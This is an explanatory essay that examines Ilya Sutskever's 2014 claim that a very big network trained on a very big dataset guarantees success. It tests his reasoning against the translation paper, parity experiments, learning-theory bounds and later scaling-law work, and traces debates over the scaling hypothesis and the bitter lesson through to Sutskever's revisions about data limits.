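# Ilya Sutskever's claim that a big dataset and a big neural network guarantee success

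## What Sutskever claimed in 2014 and why he believed it

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped start the present era of neural networks. He wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that did much better than its rivals, with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. He later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In December 2014, as a research scientist at Google, he gave a talk on machine translation at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montréal. He concluded on one slide that if you have a very big dataset and you train a very big neural network, success is guaranteed, a claim that went well beyond translation. Ten years later he called that slide arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the conjecture that enlarging simple networks, their data and their computing power is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general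 intelligence.

A neural network is a program made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on. Training sets the network's parameters, which are mostly these weights, and a network's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Platt (2014), in *Machine Learning Trends from NIPS 2014*, compared the parameters to a set of knobs that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training aims to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the data. It usually does this by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, changes all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats. Backpropagation is the procedure for calculating those effects.

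In supervised learning, the data come as pairs of an input and its correct output, or label, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it, or an English sentence and its French translation. The goal is generalisation, which means doing well on cases that differ from those seen in training, and a low loss on the training pairs is only a means to it. A network that does well on its training pairs but badly on new ones has overfitted.

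### The translation system

The talk presented work that three Google researchers published the same year. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, wanted a general method for tasks whose inputs and outputs vary in length, which ordinary networks of the time could not handle. They used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running internal state. One LSTM reads the English sentence, and its final state, 8,000 numbers whatever the sentence's length, goes to a second LSTM that writes the French. If v is that state, the system assigns a translation y₁, y₂, … the probability

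p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, y₁, y₂) × …

so each word depends on the source sentence and on the words already written. Training raises the average log probability of the correct translations. To translate a new sentence, the program extends a handful of the most probable partial translations word by word and keeps the best.

Each network had four layers and 384 million parameters. The training set contained 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French words. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations; a higher score is better. Their baseline was a phrase-based system, the established statistical approach, which builds a translation from short stretches of text.

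| System | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|
| One network, source sentence in normal order | 26.17 |
| One network, source sentence reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five networks averaged, source reversed | 34.81 |
| Five networks re-ranking the baseline's candidate translations | 36.5 |
| Best system on this test set in 2014 | 37.0 |

The neural system scored 34.81 BLEU against 33.30 for the phrase-based system, the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a phrase-based one on a large translation task. Some of the evidence suggests that larger networks work better. Each extra layer cut perplexity, a measure of the network's uncertainty about the next word, by nearly 10%, and averaging five networks added about four points over using one.

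But a similar gain came from a change that added no parameters and no data. Feeding in the English sentence backwards, with the French left in normal order, raised a single network's score by more than four points. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation, but they believed that reversal puts the first few English words close to the first few French ones, which gives gradient descent some short, easy links to learn before the long ones. Without reversal, the system would have scored near 30, below the baseline, if averaging had helped the unreversed networks about as much as the reversed ones. Sutskever would then have had a much weaker result to generalise from in his talk.

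### The slide and its variants

The conclusion above is in Sutskever's own words, from a December 2024 talk in which he revisited his 2014 talk. Microsoft lists a recording of the 2014 talk under the paper's title. Several versions of the conclusion from closer to 2014 survive elsewhere, and they differ in important ways.

The paper's introduction states the claim most carefully. Supervised training is said to work whenever the labelled training set has enough information to specify the network's parameters. So if some setting of the parameters gives good results, backpropagation "will find these parameters and solve the problem." This is as confident as the slide, but it adds those two conditions.

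In *Overview*, Guerzhoy (2016) taught at the University of Toronto from slides that he credited to Sutskever. The slide headed "Success is guaranteed" requires a big enough network, a big enough *labelled* training set and a big enough GPU budget. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) kept these three conditions in *Success is the only possible outcome*. The lecturers may have edited the text, so the words may not be Sutskever's. Still, the GPU condition fits what he recalled in a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. He said he had expected backpropagation to work, and his main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power for a convincing result.

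He was a little more guarded in an interview with Beyer (2015) for O'Reilly, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He said that if you train a very large and deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed."

The word "labelled" narrows the claim more than anything else in these versions. In January 2015 Sutskever called unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels, "completely mysterious and incomprehensible". He explained to Beyer that in supervised learning, training reduces the error you care about, so you are done once that error is low on new cases. Unsupervised learning is always a means to some other task, and he could not even say what one should want from it. The 2014 claim therefore did not cover what is now called pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next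 piece of text in a very large collection. The claim could be extended to pre-training by treating the next word as a label, but it would then guarantee only that the model predicts text well. Whether the model would also gain reasoning or any other ability is a separate question.

### Step one: good parameters exist

Sutskever gave his reasons a few weeks after the talk in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on the blog of Yisong Yue, a machine-learning professor at Caltech. He starts from two requirements. A model must be powerful, meaning that some setting of its parameters solves the problem, and trainable, meaning that an algorithm can find that setting.

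The argument that large neural networks are powerful rests on a comparison with the brain. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second. If a person does something in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face, no neuron involved has fired more than about ten times. The brain's calculation can therefore have taken only about ten sequential steps, however many neurons worked in parallel at each step. A network with ten layers also performs ten sequential steps. This is the basis for the premise, called the deep learning hypothesis in the Toronto slides, that a large ten-layer network can do whatever a person can do in a fraction of a second.

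The comparison also limits how large the network needs to be, which Sutskever considers very important. Many older methods can solve any problem in principle. For example, a program could memorise the right answer to every possible input, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, and no computer could store them all. The brain is not exponentially large, so a network of manageable size should be enough for anything people do quickly.

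Sutskever acknowledged that his premise about neurons was a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact. He wrote that real neurons might be much less powerful than artificial ones. They might also be much more powerful, in which case ten firings would amount to more than ten layers.

A second weakness is that the argument from neurons does not cover the translation system he had presented. Nobody translates a sentence in a tenth of a second, and the LSTMs took more than ten steps, since they made forty passes through four layers each to read twenty words and write twenty. In a January 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever described the move from fixed inputs to sequences as "mainly a technicality". That is fair for the training method but not for the argument from neurons, and the evidence that good parameters existed for translation was simply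 that the researchers had found some. For tasks that take a person an hour of thought, the hypothesis gives his claim no direct support.

### Step two: gradient descent finds them

The second step of an argument for guaranteed success, that training will work, rests on experience alone, and Sutskever knew that theory was against him. The loss of a deep network is a non-convex function of its parameters, so a method that only ever reduces the loss can end at a poor solution. Sutskever notes that for one family of datasets, finding the best network is NP-hard even with just three hidden units (units between input and output), which means that no efficient method for it is known and most researchers expect that none exists. On the podcast he said that there are "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training will succeed, "and yet it does".

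In about 2010 James Martens, who worked with Sutskever, trained a ten-layer network from random initial weights, without the layer-by-layer pretraining that was popular at the time. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he combined this evidence that such networks could be trained with the fact that the brain uses roughly ten layers to recognise an object. He concluded that a big network trained on lots of labelled data "must succeed". AlexNet followed once Krizhevsky had written fast enough code for GPUs.

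Yet the history he tells also shows how much depended on the training method. For years researchers believed that gradient descent could not train deep networks, because it failed whenever they tried. The cause was random starting weights that were too small. If each layer halves the signal, ten layers leave about a thousandth of it, so the output hardly depends on the input and gradient descent cannot improve the network. Neither a bigger network of the same kind nor more data would have fixed this. Sutskever lists three changes since the 1980s: faster computers, larger datasets, and knowledge of how to train deep networks, which nobody had then. The same post gives thirteen pieces of practical advice, including how to set the starting weights and the learning rate (how much to change the weights at each step), and presents them as everything one needs.

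Sutskever's own experiment with parity is the best test of this step. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. He trained networks to do this for strings of 25 and 29 bits, but never succeeded with 31. Training failed even though a powerful enough network and enough data were both available. One hidden layer of 31 suitable units can compute the answer exactly, and a one-line program can generate as many labelled examples as anyone likes.

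Sutskever did not say that longer strings were impossible, and he wondered whether larger starting weights would have helped. His explanation was that gradient descent depends on easy correlations. A network first learns the most obvious link between input and output, which then lets it learn a subtler one. Parity has no obvious links, unlike photographs and sentences, which have many. Changing any single bit flips the answer, so neither a single bit nor a weighted sum of the bits helps predict it. The reversal trick fits this explanation well, since its inventors thought it worked by supplying easy links that the task lacked in its normal order. If the explanation is right, the slide's claim needs a further condition about the structure of the problem, and the size of the dataset does not show whether that condition is met.

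### Step three: enough data prevents overfitting

The last step does have a theorem behind it. Sutskever credits Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". Suppose that training picks one function out of N possible ones, using m examples drawn independently from the same source as the later test cases. For any single function fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the N functions is at most N times as large:

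2N · e^(−2mε²)

This becomes small once m is somewhat larger than (ln N) / 2ε². The amount of data needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions.

If each of a network's P parameters is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32P) different networks of that shape, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32P. Sutskever concludes that a network will not overfit much once it has more than about 32 training cases per parameter, or a small multiple of 4 per parameter if only 4 bits of each weight matter.

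His own translation system had far too few training cases to satisfy this rule. With 384 million parameters, it required about 12.3 billion cases at 32 bits, or about 1.5 billion at 4 bits. He had 12 million sentence pairs, too few by a factor of roughly 1,000 at 32 bits and 128 at 4 bits. A more generous count treats every French word as a case, because the network predicts the translation word by word. That gives 348 million cases, which is still less than one per parameter, and the theorem requires independent cases, which words in the same sentence are not. The rule is also lenient because it leaves out the factor that depends on ε. Under the formula above, keeping the two error rates within ten percentage points of each other requires about 35 times as many cases as the rule does.

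The system worked even though, by Sutskever's own count, its training set did not have "enough information to specify the network's parameters", the condition in his paper's introduction. This does not contradict the theorem, under which enough data rules out overfitting but too little does not necessarily cause it. The theorem therefore cannot explain the result he was presenting. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he called the theory "very incomplete" because networks with more parameters than data often do not overfit either. His practical claim went further than the proof supported, and the reason it held was unknown.

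Even where the bound applies, it guarantees only that error on new cases will be close to error on the training cases. Both can be high if gradient descent gets stuck, as it did on parity. The new cases must also come from the same source as the training cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network trained on news articles and then given poetry.

### What counts as success

Sutskever was more cautious in the post than on the slide. He admits that nobody can know in advance which problems a deep network will solve, although success on a similar problem often makes it possible to tell. That is hard to reconcile with a guarantee. He also writes in his summary that the best network will solve the problem, "or at least come close to solving it".

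In the paper, success meant beating the phrase-based baseline while trailing the best system of the day by about two points. Sutskever told Beyer that deep learning might not solve a problem perfectly but would do better than was possible without it. One of the podcast's hosts thought that optimisation theorists defined success too narrowly, since they ask for the best possible solution where engineers only need a good one. *Machine Translation with RNN* (Guerzhoy, 2017), a further set of Toronto class slides credited to Sutskever, includes samples of French-to-English output. Most are readable. In one, which the slide labels as nonsense, a committee recommends that pilots "ask passengers to stop their aircraft from landing in instruments", where the original was about switching off devices during instrument landings. Whether a system that occasionally produces such a sentence counts as a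 success depends on who needs the translation.

The claim is very hard to refute because it doesn't put a number on "very big" or set a fixed standard for success. If a network does badly, a defender can say that the network or dataset was too small, or that the labels were too dirty. If it does moderately well, the defender can call that success. Parity at 31 bits looks like a counterexample, but a defender can still say that a larger network might have learned it.

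Sutskever had made a more specific claim a year earlier. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* summarises 2013 talks by him and Jeff Dean, also of Google. Both were confident that, with enough training data, large ten-layer networks could match humans at any perception task that takes a tenth of a second, and both admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on empirical evidence. The 2013 claim specifies the kind of task, the depth of the network and the standard to meet, and leaves only the amount of data open. A task that people do at a glance but such networks fail at, however much data they get, would disprove it.

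## The view that scale is the main driver of progress

The 2014 slide was about one task at a time. Over the following years, a broader view took hold that AI progress comes mainly from more parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model), and that ingenious design matters much less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that stronger neural networks are "just" weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. The view is still current at OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki now has Sutskever's old post of chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki says he thinks modern AI's seemingly diverse techniques for separate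 abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Supporters of this view argue that to predict human writing very well, a network has to model whatever the writing depends on, including arithmetic, physical common sense and other people's motives. One simple training goal therefore covers much of what people know. They add that prediction improves smoothly as networks and datasets grow, and that abilities nobody designed appear as they do. They also argue that over some seventy years, researchers who bet against raw computation have usually been wrong.

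This argument draws on several different claims, which people often merge when they argue about "scaling".

| Claim | Content | What would refute it | Does another claim follow from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's slide | A very big network trained on a very big dataset will succeed at its task | A task with ample data at which ever larger networks keep failing (hard to show, since the slide gives no sizes) | No. Success could come in jumps, and nobody may be able to supply a dataset for general intelligence |
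| Scaling laws | Loss falls along a fitted curve as parameters, data and compute grow | Larger, properly trained models whose loss departs from the curve | No. The curve covers loss only, not tasks or rival methods |
| Scaling hypothesis | Enlarging simple networks, their data and their compute is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence | Large increases in scale that stop adding abilities, with some different mechanism needed to go further | No. Hand-built methods might still get there sooner, and some narrow tasks might stay out of reach |
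| Bitter lesson | General methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge | Fields where built-in knowledge keeps winning as compute grows | No. The winning method need not be a neural network, and it may fall short of general intelligence |

### How loss falls with scale

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data and compute. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to transformers, the type of network that has largely replaced the LSTM in language work, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

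When data and compute were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N, with a fitted constant N₀:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. For optimally allocated compute, the exponent is only about 0.050, so halving the loss takes about 2^20, or a million, times as much compute. These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that size matters more than design, although all the shapes compared were transformers.

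Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed the advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which should fall towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run and taken losses from partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which skewed the advice towards size.

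To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it did better on most tests. Some of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's improved optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), which helped small models in separate trials. Even so, the result showed that parameter count alone was a poor guide to progress.

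The same researchers fitted a formula with both quantities in it, where D is the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to Chinchilla and some larger hypothetical models, except in the last column, which uses a corrected fit from 2024.

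| Parameters | Tokens | Network term | Data term | Loss | Loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The formula shows why the claim on the slide needs both a very big dataset and a very big network. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network cannot bring the loss below 1.85, because adding parameters does not reduce the data term. Returns also diminish quickly. The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 0.05, and all further increases combined lower it by less than 0.04. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises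 from 14% in the first row to 16% in the third.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) produced the 2024 fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the original data points that they recovered from a published chart. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, and the original paper then rounded the results. Its error ranges were also far too narrow, since ranges that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Chinchilla used 20, which agrees with the corrected formula. The correction also raises E, the level at which scaling would stop helping, from 1.69 to about 1.82, so the uncertainty in E is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters.

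Training on twenty tokens per parameter became a popular rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

The constants also depend on the training method, and a better method can achieve a lower loss than the old curve predicts. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. With an unchanged method, each further tenfold increase in scale should lower the loss by less than the one before. A sevenfold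 acceleration therefore points to much faster growth in scale, better methods, or both. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suspects that more efficient use of compute plays a very large part. If that is right, the recent record is stronger evidence that pre-training is important than that sheer size drives progress.

### Why falling loss does not say what a model can do

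Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Branwen gives the example of a sentence that introduces a woman called Janelle and then says what "she" likes. Any reader would notice if a model wrote "he" instead. Yet always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing at random, lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Rarer skills affect the average even less. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on a correct step of reasoning, and a model goes from giving the right token a 50% probability in those cases to giving it 100%. Its loss falls by (ln 2)/10,000, or about 0.00007. In the table, the loss falls by over six hundred times as much between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters. That drop could include hundreds of new skills of this kind, or none if the model has only become better at guessing names and stock phrases,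 and the formula gives the same loss in both cases.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, meaning it predicted text better, in every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. This was a good guide to its overall result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but not to its result in each subject. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two, and did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of the lower scores may be due to chance, since several subjects have only about a hundred questions.

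Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores) and letting models write out their reasoning before answering. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises Pachocki's post, written-out reasoning does not reduce a model's loss. A developer could therefore make a model much better at mathematics without changing its loss.

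Pachocki nevertheless wants AI developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. His figures link lower loss to more capable models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (These numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's, which come from different text.) He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The summary does not specify which ones, and a scaling law cannot predict them. Someone has to build the model and test it, or find a separate pattern that links loss to the task.

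### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train. It was trained only to predict the next token of internet text, yet after seeing a few examples in its input, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve the analogy questions from American college entrance exams. GPT-2 had needed extra training for most such uses. Branwen had expected the scaling curves to flatten before 100 billion parameters and was surprised that they did not.

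GPT-3 went well beyond Sutskever's 2014 claim, which promised success on the task a network is trained for, by succeeding at tasks it had not been trained for. It was also trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 32 training cases per parameter that Sutskever's argument from learning theory required.

Branwen explains the result with what he calls the pretraining thesis. A model first learns how often each letter occurs, then which words exist, then which words go together. These patterns are easy to learn and lower the loss quickly. Its remaining errors then involve things like who is still alive in a story, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, and it can keep improving only by getting those right too. By his figures, people predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and a model that matched them on every possible text would be hard to tell from someone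 who understands the text.

He admits that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3. It felt like a magic trick, he writes, because it shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent but not that training would ever produce one. He thought training might need more text than exists, the network might use all its capacity on surface detail, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 persuaded him, and many others, that these obstacles were smaller than he had feared.

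He puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73 and concludes that loss had halved, but he seems to have mixed units. The first number is a base-2 logarithm, while the formula behind the second appears to use natural logarithms. If it does, GPT-2's loss in the same units is about 2.3, and the fall is about a quarter. The same striking change in ability would then have come with a smaller improvement in prediction, which makes the link between the two even harder to interpret. He then asks what a further fall to about 1.24 would bring, and answers "I don't know." As far as he knew, nobody else did either, and nobody had made a numerical prediction of when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

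The essay distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can just train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which the essay attributes to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, although each part can then scale. GPT-3 is evidence for the strong version within text, because OpenAI had changed little apart from size.

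Even the strong version leaves room for dispute, because it applies only "once" a suitable architecture exists. If general intelligence turns out to need another invention, supporters can count that as part of finding the architecture, while opponents can count it as proof that scale was not enough. Branwen himself called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined future systems that would add planning and reinforcement learning.

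*larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the enthusiasts' argument, starting from the premise that loss will keep falling with more compute and data and no new ideas. Its author, a sceptic, expected larger models to produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning but to stay weak at such reasoning compared with their other abilities, and thought that "little will come of it". The mathematical results that Pachocki reports contradict that prediction. They are weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis, because today's leading models also rely on reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, so scale in pre-training may have been necessary for the results but not sufficient.

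### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton was writing a year before GPT-3 about how researchers should spend their time. He argued that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, so they improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This is satisfying and helps in the short run, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of using far more computation.

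Sutton's cases come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning. The chess program hardly learned at all, so his lesson cannot be specifically about big networks and big datasets.

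The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Image-labelling networks succeed partly because people designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appears. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and assemble the dataset, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red. Brooks argues that collecting enough labelled images to teach the network this is just another way of building the knowledge in. He also wanted to count all the resources used, including energy. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, while a human brain runs on 20.

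Some of Brooks's argument looks weaker now. In 2020, Branwen could already cite image networks that lacked the built-in design Brooks describes but matched the best alternatives once they were large enough. Brooks's point about where the human work goes has held up better. Chinchilla beat Gopher because people had worked out a better way to use the same compute. But such work is general and becomes more useful as compute grows, so it fits Sutton's advice quite well. He and Brooks disagree mostly about whether to call it human knowledge.

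Many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton isn't sure that they should. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), he agreed that language models use massive computation. He added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written, and the supply of such writing is limited. He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

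This is a stricter test than he used in his 2019 essay. There he counted deep learning's success in speech recognition as a step in the right direction, although those systems also learned from huge training sets that came from people. He criticized researchers for building their own ideas of how thinking works into programs, and training a network on the internet doesn't do that. By the 2025 standard, Sutskever's translation system would be a poor example too, since it learned from 12 million sentence pairs that people had translated.

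Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience, given that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said it always had been in practice, because people get locked into it. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel still expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and thought the systems those models then build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

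Sutton bases this argument on a historical pattern. When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once AI systems could do the research themselves, Sutton called it an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

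## How Sutskever revised the claim

Sutskever has never withdrawn the 2014 claim, but from 2023 onwards he changed his account of the obstacles to it. The first he gave was the time it takes to build data centres, and the last was a fault in how models learn. In 2026 his company announced that it was ready to scale up again.

### Slower scaling in 2023

In the Stanford eCorner interview clip *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Sutskever explained why scaling had gone so fast between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Organisations already had large data centres but did not use them for single training runs, so they only had to reassign the machines. By 2023 the runs were so big that further growth required new construction. He expected a few big improvements and many small ones elsewhere to keep progress "very robust". When the interviewer asked whether larger language models had reached their limit, as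 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had suggested, Sutskever replied that "of course the larger neural net will be better", but at great effort and cost. He still believed that larger networks would perform better, but no longer expected them to keep growing at the old pace.

He had also spoken to Patel a month earlier. One part of that interview is headed "New ideas are overrated", which is stronger than anything Sutskever said in it. He said that inventing new ideas is a modest part of research, and that understanding existing ideas and puzzling results matters more. He called AlexNet "a new understanding of very old things". He said that big networks and backpropagation were both old, but that it took a giant conceptual breakthrough to see how much they could do together.

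Most of his later doubts appear in this interview in a milder form. He thought current methods would go "really, really far" but would probably not be the final form of general intelligence. He expected data to run out one day, though the supply was "still quite good". He also said that the link between predicting the next word and reasoning was complicated. He said OpenAI had given up robotics because even a hundred robots would have been a giant operation that produced little data, and he had seen no path to success without a very big dataset.

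### What he defended in 2024

On 13 December 2024 Sutskever returned to the conference where he had shown the slide, which had been renamed NeurIPS and was held in Vancouver that year. He accepted a "Test of Time" award for the translation paper, according to Nukta's *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* (2024). He told the audience that much of the 2014 work was correct and some of it "not so much".

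He summed up the work as a large network, trained on a large dataset, that predicts text one token at a time. Others had built such predictors before, but he argued that his team was the first to really believe that training one well enough would give them whatever they wanted. The mistakes he identified were in the engineering. He now thought it unwise to have put each layer of the network on its own GPU, which made training only about 3.5 times faster on eight GPUs.

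Sutskever said one could argue, "if one is charitable", that the slide had proved correct. That reading is somewhat charitable because the successes he had in mind, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, came from pre-training, which the 2014 claim did not cover.

Sutskever praised connectionism most strongly, the idea that large networks of simple units can produce intelligence. He said that if an artificial neuron is roughly like a biological one, then a very large network, perhaps a little smaller than a brain, could be set up to do almost everything people do. This claim goes well beyond his deep learning hypothesis, which covered only what a person can do in a fraction of a second.

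*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the neuron comparison "extraordinarily dubious". It describes the comparison as a case of greedy reductionism, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for rushing to explain something complex with too simple a theory. The post slightly overstates the premise, since Sutskever needs the two kinds of neuron to be similar, not equivalent. But the criticism applies more strongly to the 2024 version, which draws a much larger conclusion from the same comparison. In 2025, Sutskever repeated an old caveat to Patel, that human neurons might do more computing than people think.

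He also said that networks fall short of brains in one respect, because a brain works out how to rewire itself, while the best training algorithms need about as many data points as the network has parameters. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and a 15-year-old has lived for only about half a billion seconds. If connections are comparable to parameters, people learn from far less data than this rule would require. He mentioned this only briefly in 2024, but a year later it was his main objection.

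### Only one internet

Sutskever then said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him as saying that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data", but added that the existing data would still take developers quite far.

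Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text, and a ten-thousandfold increase calls for a hundred times as much. Once the text runs out, a developer can enlarge only the network, which doesn't reduce the part of the loss caused by limited data.

Sutskever's doubts in 2024 don't contradict his 2014 claim. His slide described what would happen if someone had a very big dataset, and he later doubted that anyone could keep getting bigger ones. He gave up only the assumption that developers could always meet that condition.

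The fossil-fuel comparison makes the limit look stricter than it is. Fuel is gone once burned, but a developer can train on the same text again or find a method that learns more from it. Sutskever allowed for this in 2025, when he said Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training for its Gemini models. Because he predicted the end of pre-training "as we know it", he would be right if a new recipe made better use of the same internet or if pre-training ended altogether.

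For what might come next, he listed other people's ideas and did not choose between them:

- Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. He was sure something would eventually come of them.
- Synthetic data, meaning training data that models generate. He said that working out what this should mean in practice was a big challenge.
- More compute at the time of answering, as in OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies.

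Only synthetic data would directly replace the missing text. Using extra compute when a model answers improves the output of a model already trained on the existing text. Sutskever had a stake in that approach, since the joint announcement by his company and NVIDIA (2026) credits him with leading the research behind o1.

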